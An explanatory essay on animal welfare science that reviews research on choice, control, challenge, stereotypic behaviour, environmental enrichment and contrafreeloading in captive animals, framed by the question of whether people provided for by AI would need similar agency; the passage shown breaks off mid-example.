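# Do captive animals need control, choice and challenge as well as care, and would people provided for by AI?

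## What do provision, choice, control and challenge mean, and how is animal welfare measured?

Animal welfare science studies how well life goes for the animals that people keep on farms and in zoos, laboratories and homes. For its first decades, the field dealt mainly with pain, fear and other forms of suffering. *Positive Welfare and the Like* (Rault, Hintze and colleagues, 2020) traces newer research on what makes a captive life good to about 2000. Researchers in this area often argue that, besides food and care, an animal needs some influence over its surroundings, and things to do that take effort.

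Gus, a well-known polar bear at the Central Park Zoo in New York, had a pool, regular meals and veterinary care, but in 1994 he spent much of his time swimming figure eights, according to Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores*. A zoo spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that he was "actually healthy" and had only a mild neurosis, in a passage that Gothamist (2013) reprinted when he died. WCS, the society that runs the zoo, says he was then given objects to move about, training sessions with rewards, and food he had to forage for. The zoo also put him on the antidepressant Prozac. The swimming decreased over some months but never stopped altogether, and because so many things changed at once, nobody can say which of them helped. For people, the question is whether they would still need to act for themselves and have goals that take effort if advanced AI met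 their every need.

### The terms, in one enclosure

Provision means supplying food, shelter, safety and health care without the recipient having to do anything for them. Gus had plenty of it. People often use the other terms loosely in ordinary speech, and *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) sets out to distinguish them. Choice is selecting one of at least two options. Control is the ability to produce a desired result predictably by one's own action. A challenge is a task that takes skill and attention and that the individual can master.

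If keepers leave fish in a bowl for a captive bear every morning, warm its den and look after its teeth, they give it only provision. If they also hide a fish behind one of two hatches, chosen by coin toss, and let the bear open only one, it has a choice but no control over whether it gets that fish. A button that drops a fish at every press gives the bear control, but it poses no challenge and offers only one thing. A box with a stiff latch that takes the bear a week to learn is a challenge. If the keepers fill the box on random days, though, skill at the latch does not reliably bring fish, so the bear has challenge without control over the food. An enclosure could have all this equipment and still lack adequate provision, because the bear gets too little to eat and has an untreated abscess.

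Choice and control partly overlap. A bear with one button can also leave it alone, which is a sort of choice, and Englund and Cronin regard choosing as the main way animals exercise control. *Updating the Five Provisions* (2026) goes further and would not count the two hatches as an appropriate choice, because the animal's actions must lead to meaningful outcomes. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it affects how experiments are interpreted, since an animal that picks between two identical foods has a choice under only one of these definitions.

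Agency is self-motivated, goal-directed engagement with the surroundings, and Englund and Cronin say it requires both control and a challenge that the animal can master. They also reserve the word for activity that goes beyond immediate needs, such as building skills, gathering information or pursuing plans. If the keepers fill the latched box every day and also leave the bowl full, the bear has what the definition requires. Because a task counts as a challenge only if the animal can master it, the general claim that challenge is good for animals is hard to refute. Researchers can still test which tasks a given animal can master and whether having them makes it better off.

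Špinka (2019), in *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, casts the net wider. He takes agency to be any engagement with the environment that comes from inner motivation, and grades it in four levels:

- passive or reactive agency, where the animal does nothing or only responds to events;
- action-driven agency, the daily business of getting food, keeping safe and feeding young;
- competence-building agency, where it explores, plays or learns things for later use;
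- aspirational agency, the planned pursuit of long-term goals, which he thinks is much less prominent in other animals than the two levels below it.

A pygmy shrew that has to eat at least once an hour to survive the winter is therefore exercising agency as Špinka uses the word, whereas Englund and Cronin would look for behaviour that goes beyond getting the next meal. Špinka's lowest level of agency also allows for rest. A polar bear mother who lies in her snow den for months is doing what suits her, and an observer who assumed that every idle animal was deprived would misjudge her.

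*The agency domain and behavioral interactions* (Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb, 2023) defines agency as a capacity for voluntary, self-generated, goal-directed behaviour that the animal is motivated to perform. An animal in a bare cage can keep this capacity but lose the opportunity to use it. Littlewood and colleagues treat choice, control and challenge as qualities by which an assessor can judge such opportunities. "This caged animal has no agency" can therefore be true in Englund and Cronin's sense but false in Littlewood and colleagues' sense.

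### Three views of welfare

Whether Gus was doing badly depends partly on how we define welfare. *Understanding animal welfare* (Fraser, 2008) groups the common definitions into three kinds, based on basic health and functioning, natural living, and affective states (pleasant or unpleasant feelings). The zoo's spokeswoman was talking mostly about health. Someone concerned with natural living would point out that a polar bear in a city pool has no seals to hunt, while someone concerned with feelings would ask how Gus felt as he swam that figure eight.

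Fraser uses a dispute about pigs to show that the choice of welfare measures can change the conclusion. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union reviewed the research on gestation stalls, in which a pregnant sow cannot walk about or socialise, and found serious welfare problems in even the best stalls. Australian scientists then reviewed much the same literature and concluded that stalls could meet the welfare requirements of pigs. The Australians relied on survival, weight gain, litter size, disease and similar measures, reasoning that any significant risk to welfare would affect these. The Europeans also considered fear, frustration and the lack of anything to root in or explore.

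Fraser attributes the disagreement to values. That seems right for most of it, but the Australian premise is at least partly factual, and a case Fraser describes counts against it. Some decades earlier, the psychologist Harry Harlow wanted a colony of disease-free monkeys, so he took infant macaques from their mothers within hours of birth and raised them in separate cages. Their physical health was excellent, but they stared into space, circled their cages and rocked for long periods with their heads in their hands.

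Natural living is also unreliable as a sole standard. Fraser cites high mortality among newborn piglets in outdoor units and heavy parasite loads in organic chickens. Englund and Cronin add that fleeing a predator is natural, while some animals enjoy unnatural activities such as computer tasks. The most common view among researchers is now probably that welfare depends on how animals feel. According to Rault and colleagues, lay people tend to have a broader idea of a good animal life, which includes living naturally.

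The view of welfare we choose determines what would count as evidence that control and challenge matter. On the health view, they matter if animals that have them live longer or fall ill less. On the feelings view, they matter if they make the animal feel better, immediately or later. But *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* explains that some defenders of natural living consider such a life good in itself, not merely a means to good feelings. In their view, a bear that never has to find its own food has lost something even if it is content, and measuring its mood could not show otherwise.

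*A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare* (Rault, Bateson and 18 colleagues, 2025) defines positive welfare as flourishing through mostly positive mental states and the development of competence and resilience. It states that good physical health is not enough, and it lists choices and the active pursuit of goals among the rewarding experiences that lead to positive states. This is a considered statement of what a good life includes, but it cannot serve as evidence that choice improves welfare, because it already includes choice in its description of welfare.

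### What the measures can show

Nobody can measure a feeling directly. Littlewood and colleagues describe welfare assessment as cautious inference from observations, and each of the usual observations can mislead in a different way.

Researchers can test what an animal wants by letting it choose between options or by measuring how hard it will work for each one, but the two methods can give different results. In experiments that Englund and Cronin describe, American mink with access to both spent four times as long in nest boxes as in swimming baths. Yet they worked much harder to reach the bath, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose only when the experimenters denied them the bath. Effort is therefore a better guide to value than time spent, but it shows only what the animal wants at that moment from the options available. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer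 Interaction*, point out that animals can follow a short-term desire to their long-term harm, for example by overeating unhealthy food. Averages can also mislead. Špinka cites laboratory mice whose preferred floor temperatures differed by at least 5 °C from one mouse to another.

Abnormal behaviour is easier to see. It includes stereotypic behaviour, which means repetitive, unvarying movements with no apparent function, such as pacing or bar-biting. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, tested whether the amount of pacing shows how bored an animal is. They reasoned that a bored animal should take more interest in everything, an apathetic one less interest in everything, and one that had lost its capacity for pleasure less interest in rewards. Of their 29 mink, 16 had spent about seven months in a plain wire cage with a nest box. The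 other 13 had spent that time in the same kind of cage with a tunnel to a second, wider one that had running water, shelves and toys.

The experimenters presented ten stimuli, including a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, a scented candle, puffs of air and the glove that handlers wore. The mink from plain cages made contact sooner with every type of stimulus, pleasant or not, and showed no more fear than the other mink, which fits boredom. Mink that paced more were, if anything, less interested in the stimuli, though this correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An animal that seldom paces may therefore still be bored. Because the mink from plain cages were quicker to touch even the glove, quick contact in a preference test doesn't necessarily mean that an animal likes what it touches.

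Stress hormones are useful for measuring welfare when the cause of the stress is clear. Fraser describes research on dairy calves in which cortisol jumped just after dehorning. A local anaesthetic blocked the jump, but cortisol rose some hours later, probably when the anaesthetic wore off. Adding a painkiller prevented this second rise, so cortisol tracked pain closely enough to guide treatment. Cortisol is less useful for judging whether an animal's life is dull. Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* that it may reflect a passing response rather than a lasting state. Boredom can also occur without much arousal, so a normal cortisol level does not rule it out.

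The judgement bias test is an attempt to get at mood. In the version most common with dogs, a researcher teaches the dog that a bowl on one side of the room holds food and a bowl on the other side does not. The researcher then puts the bowl somewhere in between and times the dog's approach. A quick approach suggests that the dog expects good news. Since some dogs simply run faster than others, many researchers convert the time into a score:

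score = 100 × (time to middle − time to food side) ÷ (time to empty side − time to food side)

A dog that takes 2 seconds to reach the food side, 10 the empty side and 4 the middle scores 25. A score of 0 would mean it reached the middle as quickly as the food side.

The idea comes from work on people, whose moods affect how they interpret ambiguous information, and the first animal version used rats and tones. Gazzano and colleagues reviewed 32 studies in dogs and found mixed results. Dogs that did nosework, a scent-searching activity, became more optimistic. New toys had no effect on the score, and neither did separating shelter dogs that lived in pairs, although the separated dogs' behaviour and physiology changed. Reliability is a deeper problem. In a study of 15 dogs, agreement between repeated tests ranged from 0.009 to 0.333, where 1 is perfect, and the dogs looked more pessimistic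 from session to session. In another study, skill at spatial learning accounted for 56% of the variation in approach times. A null result on this test is therefore weak evidence that mood has stayed the same, and a positive result is more trustworthy when other measures support it.

### Isolating control

Even a perfect measure of welfare would not show why the mink with toys and running water did better. They had more room, more exercise, water to wade in and a new object every month, as well as more to choose from and act upon, and any of these could explain the difference. Giving an animal more things to do changes both what happens to it and how much influence it has over what happens, so this kind of comparison cannot isolate the effect of control.

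In a yoked design, two animals experience the same events, but only one controls them. In an invented example, two marmosets, Ana and Bo, live in identical cages, each with a heat lamp and a button. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whose button works, and the result is Ana's. Whenever she presses it, both lamps come on for 20 seconds. Bo's button moves in the same way but does nothing. If Ana presses 40 times in a day, each marmoset gets 40 spells of warmth at the same moments, 13 minutes and 20 seconds in all. After some weeks, the experimenter compares the two on a measure such as cortisol or pacing. Food, space, the novelty of the lamp and the amount of heat cannot explain a difference, because they were the same for both animals.

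One pair proves little, since Ana may have been the calmer animal from the start. The experimenter needs many pairs, with a coin toss deciding which animal in each pair controls the lamp. A third group with no lamps or buttons also helps. Without it, a difference between the first two groups could mean that control helped the animals in Ana's position, or that a button that did nothing and a lamp they couldn't control harmed those in Bo's.

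Even then, two differences remain. Both marmosets get heat when Ana is cold, but Bo may already be too warm. Only Ana knows when the lamp is about to come on. Browning and Veit distinguish a direct benefit of agency, where exercising it feels good, from an indirect one, where it gets the animal something it likes. Yoking gives both marmosets the same amount of heat, but that heat may suit Ana better, so some of Ana's advantage could be indirect. A tone before each spell of heat would let Bo anticipate it. It is much harder to match the heat to Bo's wishes without giving Bo control.

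## Why do well-fed captive animals develop repetitive behaviour, and what does enrichment change?

Much of the case for giving captive animals more than food and care rests on looser comparisons than the one between Ana and Bo. Researchers study animals that pace, chew or pluck themselves in housing that keeps them alive and fed, or they improve the housing and check whether the behaviour stops. Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals performed stereotypies.

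The repetitive behaviour varies with the species. Caged carnivores tend to pace, and mink also scratch over and over at one wall of the cage. Sows bite the bars of their stalls or chew with nothing in their mouths. Giraffes lick fences and walls. Some horses sway from side to side at the stable door, and others crib-bite, gripping a rail with their teeth and often gulping air. Parrots may trace the same route around the cage, bite the bars, twirl their heads, or chew and pull out their own feathers until they can no longer fly well or keep warm.

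Latham and Mason (2010), in *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals*, trace repetitive behaviour to two processes that can work together. One is frustration, in which an animal tries to do something it wants to do but cannot finish. Wire-gnawing in laboratory mice seems to start this way. A mouse climbs on the bars, pushes its nose between them to sniff at what is outside, and occasionally bites the wire. Over time it bites more and sniffs less, until it only gnaws.

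Frustration can explain why feeding an animal enough does not always stop repetitive behaviour. A pellet may contain all the nutrients a parrot needs from a nut, but the parrot may still want to crack something. But farmers restrict the feed of pregnant sows, so a sow that bites her bars may just be hungry. In that case the remedy is more food, which has nothing to do with agency.

The second process is a change in the brain. To switch actions, an animal has to suppress the one it has just finished, which depends on circuits in the forebrain. In animals from barren housing, these circuits may work badly, so the animal repeats a movement it no longer has any reason to make, which researchers call perseveration. Dogs that perform stereotypies tend to persist longer than other dogs with a learned response after it stops earning a reward. This is only a correlation, and the dogs may have been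 unusually persistent to begin with.

An animal that paces because it is frustrated should stop once a better enclosure gives it what it was after, but one that paces because it has trouble stopping any action may go on even where it lacks nothing. Gus never entirely gave up his figure eights, perhaps because the zoo never found what he wanted or because he could no longer stop. Mason (1991), in *Stereotypies and Suffering*, had already warned that the amount of stereotypy need not match the amount of suffering. The two would match only if animals differed in how strongly they were motivated and in nothing else that affects the behaviour.

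### Pacing and still animals in the same cage

Mason and Latham reviewed studies that recorded stereotypies alongside other signs of welfare. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased stereotypies also reduced welfare. But among individuals within a poor environment, about 60% of accounts linked more stereotypy with better welfare, and about 20% linked it with worse welfare.

These figures are compatible, because one compares environments and the other compares animals in the same environment. On a hypothetical farm, six of ten mink in barren cages pace, and only one of ten in good cages does. The difference in pacing correctly indicates which cages are worse. But the four mink that stay still in the barren cages are not necessarily better off than the six that pace. They live in the same conditions, and may have stopped trying to change them.

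Mason and Latham discuss four mechanisms that could produce this pattern:

- do-it-yourself enrichment, where the movement gives the animal some of what the original behaviour would have given it, as when a calf sucks on a bar;
- a "mantra effect", where repetition itself is calming;
- habit, where the movement has become automatic and carries on after its cause has gone;
- perseveration.

Do-it-yourself enrichment and the mantra effect would make the pacing animal better off, while habit and perseveration would only make pacing a poor guide to how the animal feels now.

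The percentages count accounts and do not measure how large the effects were. A correlation among cage-mates also cannot show that pacing helps, since hardier animals may have more energy to pace. If pacing does help, stereotypic animals should have lower levels of stress hormones than their neighbours. According to *Plasma cortisol and faecal cortisol metabolites concentrations in stereotypic and non-stereotypic horses*, attempts to find such a link have given contradictory results. Breeding records also conflict. Striped mice that perform stereotypies reproduce better than those that don't, but stereotypic mares reproduce worse. *Changes in Stereotypies* (2022) adds that long-term problems of this kind usually occur without raised cortisol. A normal cortisol level in a crib-biting horse could therefore mean that crib-biting calms the horse, or that cortisol does not reflect the problem.

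Stillness has received less attention, partly because it is less striking. *Doing nothing and what it looks like*, a study of inactivity in cattle, points out that an inactive animal may be relaxed or basking in the sun, or bored or in something like depression. Finer distinctions, such as whether the animal's eyes are open, may help to tell these states apart. In the mink experiment from the previous section, animals that spent more time lying still with their eyes open were quicker to touch the rewarding stimuli, as one would expect of bored animals, though the link did not pass Meagher and Mason's strict correction for multiple tests. In pinyon jays, lower activity may instead be a good sign. *Less activity means improved welfare?* reports that jays housed in pairs moved about less because they performed fewer stereotypies.

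So a pacing animal may be coping better than a still one, but someone has to check this in each case. This also matters for treatment, because surgeons can operate on a horse's neck to stop it crib-biting. If crib-biting was helping the horse, the operation leaves it worse off, even though it looks cured to its owner. Mason and Latham advise against reducing stereotypies except by dealing with what motivates them.

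### Which parrots have problems

Similar housing suits some species much better than others. In some parrot species, such as grey parrots, up to 40% of pet birds damage their own feathers, while Senegal parrots in similar homes rarely do. In *Nature calls*, Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021) used such differences to investigate what parrots lack in captivity.

They ran an online survey of owners for 15 months and got usable data on 1,378 pet parrots of 50 species. For each species, they worked out how many birds damaged their feathers, how many had other oral stereotypies such as bar-biting, and how many had whole-body ones such as route-tracing. Feather damage occurred in 21% of the birds and whole-body stereotypies in 23%. To measure breeding success, they used hatch rates for 115 species from a 1991 census of private collections in the United States. They then looked for features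 of each species' biology and life in the wild that predicted these problems.

Such comparisons are tricky because related species resemble one another. If all macaws have large brains and all macaws bite their bars, a dozen macaw species may be a single coincidence, inherited from a shared ancestor and counted twelve times. Mellor and colleagues used statistical methods that allow for relatedness and repeated the analysis over 1,000 versions of the parrot family tree. They also removed each species in turn to check whether one or two unusual species were producing a result. Where a trait was correlated with how owners kept the birds, such as hand-rearing or the type of cage, they controlled for that too.

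A lack of foraging was one possible cause. Wild parrots spend 40–75% of their active time foraging, while a pet can empty its dish in minutes. Species whose wild diet needs a lot of handling, mainly tree seeds, nuts and invertebrates, had more feather damage, and this trait accounted for 16% of the variation between species. But species whose wild food takes a lot of searching had no more problems than others. If the only cause were that captive parrots don't have to work for their food, searching should have mattered too. The result fits a narrower explanation, such as a persistent urge to use the beak, which the birds direct at their own feathers. It also fits a dietary explanation, since nuts and insects contain nutrients and fibre that processed food may lack, and the birds may eat feathers to make up for it.

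Parrot species with larger brains for their body size had more stereotypies in captivity. Relative brain size accounted for 26% of the variation in oral stereotypies other than feather damage and 19% of the variation in whole-body ones, and both results held whichever species the researchers left out. The opposite result was also plausible beforehand, since a clever bird might suffer more from monotony or might adapt better, as large-brained birds do when people move them to new wild habitats. Monk parakeets, which are very successful invaders in the wild, were among the species most at risk in cages.

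Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence. The number of new feeding techniques that observers had reported in the wild, a more direct measure of flexible behaviour, did not predict any of the problems. Neither brain size nor foraging style predicted hatch rates. Mellor and colleagues suspect that this is because inbreeding and a shortage of suitable mates also affect hatching and could hide an effect of stress. They also raise the possibility that small-brained parrots are just as stressed but become apathetic instead. They think this less likely, but a survey that counts only active problems would miss it.

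A correlation across species can show that a trait predicts stereotypies in many separate branches of a family tree. It also rules out reverse causation, because biting the bars of a cage cannot have given macaws their large brains. But it cannot rule out a third factor that goes with brain size, and it does not show whether the cleverer birds within a species suffer more. Most importantly, it does not identify what captive parrots are missing. Mellor and colleagues suggest opportunities for exploration, learning or agency, but large-brained parrots might instead be more sensitive to loneliness or more determined to escape. An experiment could test their suggestion by giving the same puzzles to large- and small-brained parrot species and seeing whether stereotypies fell more in the large-brained ones.

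### What enrichment achieves

Environmental enrichment means changing captive animals' housing to improve their welfare, such as by adding nesting material, hidden food or puzzles. Zoo trials of enrichment are often small because a zoo may have only two or three animals of a species. Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005) and Shyne (2006) reviewed such trials and concluded that enrichment can reduce stereotypic behaviour, though the 2005 review found significant reductions in only about half of the cases.

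Laboratory rodents provide much larger numbers. Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, combined 214 studies of 6,495 mice and rats. Each study had compared conventional cages, which usually contain little beyond food, water and bedding, with cages that also had things such as running wheels, nesting material or objects to gnaw and explore. In most of the disease studies the experimenters had induced an illness, and the question was how badly it developed. To compare tumours with behaviour in a maze, Cait and colleagues put all the results on one scale:

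effect = (average severity in conventional cages − average severity in enriched cages) ÷ standard deviation

If tumour volumes had a standard deviation of 20 mm³, an effect size of 0.71 would mean that tumours in conventional cages were about 14 mm³ larger on average. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Condition | Studies | Effect of conventional housing (95% confidence interval) |
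|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.88) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10 | 0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.15) |
| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 (0.56 to 1.25) |
| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.49) |

Animals in conventional cages also died sooner. Their risk of death at any given time was 48% higher, and in the studies where this could be calculated, their median survival was about 9% shorter. The increase in risk was similar whether or not the experimenters had made the animals ill.

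Many of the underlying studies had weaknesses. Only 35% reported that the people assessing the outcome did not know which housing an animal came from. Among studies of animals that shared cages, more than half treated each animal as an independent case, although cage-mates live in the same conditions. There were also signs that small studies with unimpressive results had gone unpublished. Cait and colleagues removed nine small studies with extreme results and still found an average effect of 0.74. The mortality results are perhaps the most convincing, since an observer's expectations can hardly influence a count of deaths, and these studies showed no sign of publication bias. For anyone who judges welfare by health, this is strong evidence that the standard laboratory cage is inadequate.

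Farmed mink benefit from enrichment too. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), a review of animals kept for fur, cites a series of studies in which complex enrichment reduced pacing and similar behaviour in mink, as well as signs of fur-chewing and stress. Cheap objects may also help. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain* (Meagher, Ahloy Dallaire and colleagues, 2014) started with 2,032 mink on three farms. The researchers took two pairs of young mink from each of 508 families and gave one of the pairs two balls and a hanging chain or piece of hose. The mink with these objects showed several signs of better welfare or productivity. Because both pairs came from the same family, inherited differences are an unlikely explanation.

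Enrichment may also reduce boredom, which Meagher and Mason define as an unpleasant state caused by monotony or too little stimulation. They think the closest human parallel to a caged animal is a prisoner serving a life sentence. Their mink from plain cages investigated every kind of stimulus sooner than mink from enriched cages. They also ate more treats, including cat food and diced hot dog, but no more of their ordinary food, so hunger does not explain the difference. The difference in treats eaten was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The mink's interest in unpleasant stimuli, such as a puff of air, is better evidence of boredom because a stronger desire for rewards would not explain it.

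### Changing the objects

*The influence of regularly changing enrichment on the cognitive judgement bias* (Groneberg, Hoppe and colleagues, 2025) compared two good cages, whereas most trials compare a poor cage with a better one. Its 21 female rats lived in large cages with a hanging house, nesting material and wood to gnaw, plus four other objects: a shelter, a tunnel, something else to gnaw and something to climb or rest on. Ten rats kept the same four objects for months. For the other eleven, the experimenters swapped two objects early in the week and two later in the week, using a stock of 12 familiar items.

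The rats then took a judgement bias test based on touch. They learned, for example, that fine sandpaper on the floor meant half a piece of cereal in the left chamber and coarse sandpaper meant a sixth of a piece in the right one. On sandpaper of medium roughness, rats with changing objects had nearly four times the odds of making the optimistic choice, which was to go to the chamber linked with the larger reward. The groups did not differ significantly on the sandpapers closer to fine or coarse, but the middle one is the most ambiguous and so probably the best test of mood.

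Groneberg and colleagues think the rats with constant objects had grown used to them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each rat encountered the middle sandpaper only six times, and the experimenter knew which group each rat was in. The 21 rats also came from just six cages, three per treatment, and the analysis accounted for differences between rats but not between cages, so one unusual cage could have shifted the result.

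Earlier findings do not settle whether changing enrichment works better than keeping it constant. Groneberg and colleagues cite a rat experiment in which a fixed combination of different objects improved welfare but a new kind of object every week did not. In another study, mice liked having extra enrichment but did not prefer changing combinations to constant ones. Enrichment also does not always improve judgement bias scores. Access to various objects did not make grizzly bears more optimistic, and one study found no difference between pigs from enriched and barren pens. In another, pigs responded more optimistically after moving from a barren pen to an enriched one, and less optimistically after moving back.

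Valfré, Buchini and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Metrics in Pigs*, compared three ways of providing enrichment objects to 675 newly weaned piglets on a commercial farm in Brazil. Five pens had only plastic chains to chew. Five had chains and a second object, which switched each week between a rope and a plastic tube device. The last five had all three objects all the time. After about a month, the researchers let roughly 11 piglets from each treatment into an arena with tempting food and played a recording of a barking dog.

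Treatment did not affect how much attention the piglets paid to the noise or how willing they were to eat afterwards. Other behavioural results were mixed. Piglets with changing objects stood still for longer than those with all three objects (16 seconds against 6) and gave more of the harsh grunts that the researchers associate with frustration. Piglets with all three objects tried to escape more often, yet observers who did not know the treatments rated them as calmer overall. The clearest differences were in body chemistry. Piglets that had only chains had more cortisol in their hair, where it builds up over weeks, and less BDNF, a protein that supports nerve cells, in their blood.

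Valfré and colleagues had predicted that novelty would raise BDNF above the level in piglets with all three objects, but it did not. The comparison is not a clean test of novelty, because piglets with changing objects had two kinds of object at a time and the others had three. The researchers also washed the changing objects and renewed the ropes every week, so these piglets got fresher materials. The study does suggest that chains alone are too little for a weaned piglet. Every pen had objects, so the study cannot show whether chains are better than nothing.

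### How enrichment fails or wears off

According to a text on stereotypical behaviour from the Animal Welfare Institute, an American charity, enrichment usually has only a short-lived effect on laboratory animals because they lose interest in it. Rotating the objects may help, but an object can also do harm from the start. Male mice that share a cage may fight over it, and older animals may be afraid of new things or take no interest in them. Cait and colleagues identified studies with these risks in advance, and excluding them from the analysis made little difference to the overall results. However, none of the studies of grouped male mice had reported whether the objects led to fights.

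According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, enrichment seems to work better when it begins early in a mink's life. But there is no good evidence that mink get a lasting benefit from enrichment given only when they are young, for example from 4 to 15 weeks of age.

Taking enrichment away can leave an animal worse off than if it had never had any. According to Latham and Mason, some animals moved from enriched to barren housing seem to have gained protection against stereotypies. Others become more stereotypic than animals that have always lived in barren cages, presumably because they know what they have lost. A similar effect may explain why, in *Effects of temporary access to environmental enrichment* (2024), mice that visited a playpen performed more stereotypies than mice that never left their cages. The visits may have made the home cage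 more frustrating or strengthened the mice's wish to get out of it. The playpen may instead have made them more active in coping with a poor cage, in which case the extra stereotypies would not be a sign of worse welfare.

Enrichment that seems to have no effect is ambiguous in the same way as the comparison between pacing and still animals. A bear that paces as much as before in a new enclosure may feel better and still be pacing out of habit. Mason and Latham therefore warn against dismissing an enrichment just because stereotypies do not fall at once.

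### Better provision or more control?

Some of what the mice lacked in the rodent studies was more basic than things to do. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, a review of reviews, cites a study in which mice in ventilated cages without shelters showed signs of chronic cold stress. Cait and colleagues found that only a third of their studies described the conventional cage properly, and in 80% of those it had neither nesting material nor shelter. If a mouse in such a cage lives longer when given a nest, this may be because it is warmer rather than because it has more to do.

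The word "enrichment" makes a bare cage sound normal and anything added to it sound like a bonus. *Bored at home?*, a review of work on rats and mice, notes that some housing that counted as enriched 25 years ago, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, now only meets basic recommendations. Cait and colleagues would instead describe conventional housing as deprivation. On that view, their meta-analysis mainly shows that many laboratories fail to provide what mice need, and someone who doubts that animals need control as well as care could accept all of its figures.

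Other treatments change too many things at once to show which one matters. In *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition*, Suchon, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2025) kept 24 calves in pairs and took half of them to another pen for 90 minutes a day. This pen was more than ten times the size of the home pen and had ropes, a brush, different floors, hay to pull out of a barrel and three other calves. The calves taken there were no quicker at learning to tell two unfamiliar calves apart. Over the last day of training, they became slower to approach a milk reward, while the calves without the extra pen stayed quick. Suchon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the calves without the extra pen were in a worse mood. They also expected those calves to react more strongly when the reward was cut from half a litre to a tenth, but the groups did not differ. Even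 if every result had matched the predictions, the experiment could not have shown whether the cause was space, company, hay or the brush.

A few of the studies help separate the effects of things that enrichment often adds together. Cait and colleagues left out experiments in which the conventionally housed animals lived alone and the enriched ones had company, so company cannot explain their results. In nearly half of the disease studies they could classify, the only addition was a running wheel, and the benefit was about as large as in studies that added nesting material and other things as well. A wheel doesn't provide shelter, so a lack of shelter cannot fully explain the difference. But running improves fitness, which may account for some of the benefit, and Cait and colleagues suspect that they would have found differences between kinds of enrichment if the original studies had described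 the cages better. In the farm trial with balls and chains, the mink that got the objects had no more space than the others, so extra space cannot explain the result.

The experiment that gave some rats changing objects comes closest to testing whether anything matters beyond good basic housing. Both groups had shelter, nesting material, company, and plenty to gnaw and climb, yet the rats whose objects changed seemed more optimistic. The mink in plain cages also had food and a nest box, and their eagerness to investigate everything looks more like boredom than a response to cold or hunger. Poor shelter or too little food would not easily explain all of this.

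Most enrichment provides both stimulation and control, but the experimenters decided when the rats' objects changed. If the rats' mood improved, they benefited from novelty they didn't control, as a bored prisoner might be glad of a television that only the guards can switch on.

Separating the effect of building a nest from the effect of its warmth would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give some mice loose paper strips and others a finished nest that was just as warm. If both groups did equally well, warmth would be enough, but if the builders did better, that would suggest that building mattered. Wheels would be harder to test. In a yoked design, a motor could turn one mouse's wheel whenever another mouse ran. But if the mouse on the motorised wheel did worse, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was lack of control or having to run when it wanted to rest.

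## Do animals work for food they could have for nothing?

To study an activity separately from what it produces, psychologists since the 1960s have offered animals the same food both for work and for free. Contrafreeloading means working for food while identical food is freely available. Standard theories of learning and foraging predict that no animal will do it, because they assume that animals get as much food as they can for as little effort as possible.

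### Jensen's rats and Neuringer's pigeons

The psychologist Glen Jensen published the first study in 1963, described in *A review of researches on animal's "work"* (Mishima, 2016). Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever that delivered one food pellet per press. He assigned each rat at random to make 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 presses during training. Then he put a dish of 250 free pellets in the box and recorded how much each rat ate from the dish and how much it earned by pressing. Forty-four percent of the rats earned at least half of what they ate.

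Jensen concluded that rats prefer pressing a bar for food to eating for free, and suggested that they like pressing for its own sake. But 56% of his rats took most of their food from a dish of free food. In 1972 Taylor pointed out in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon* that Jensen's rats preferred earned food only after more than 640 presses in training.

In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* (Neuringer, 1969), pigeons pecked a disk to get grain although the same grain was freely available, and rats pressed a lever for pellets beside a supply of free ones. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. According to Luck Lab's *Contra-freeloading*, written by a former student of Neuringer, the animals stopped responding once the work no longer produced food, so they were not pecking and pressing just for the exercise. Such a lever gives a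 rat control, but little challenge once the rat has learned to use it.

Taylor tried to repeat the finding with 25 rats that had gone 23 hours without food. Each rat first earned 1,000 pellets by pressing a lever once for each. It then spent a day eating from a dish, with the lever covered, so that the dish would be familiar. For the next 15 days, it had 20 minutes a day in a box with the lever at one end and 300 free pellets at the other. Only three rats preferred to work. The group slightly favoured the free food on the first day, and more strongly as the days went on. Taylor then repeated the experiment with water and 25 thirsty rats. None preferred to work, and by the end they took about 95% of their water from the free supply.

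Jensen had tested his rats for only one day, so they might also have begun to eat more from the dish if he had continued. Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, likewise found that most rats preferred free food. Taylor disputed only that rats prefer to press a lever when free food is nearby, not that they will do it. Hunger may also have made Taylor's rats less willing to press. Most of them became much more likely to press as each session went on, and later research suggests that hungry animals are less inclined to work when they don't have to.

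### Willingness and preference

Researchers use two standards for contrafreeloading, and many of their disagreements come from confusing them. An animal is willing if it does some work while free food remains. It has a preference if it chooses the work more often than the free food. Suppose a goat called Nell gets four meals, each with 100 g of pellets in an open bowl and another 100 g in a box that she has to nudge open for every mouthful.

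| Meal | Eaten from the bowl | Eaten from the box | Left in the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 g | 30 g | 30 g |
| 2 | 80 g | 20 g | 20 g |
| 3 | 75 g | 25 g | 25 g |
| 4 | 95 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| Total | 320 g | 80 g | |

Nell used the box at every meal although she never emptied the bowl, so she is willing. But her preference is for the free food:

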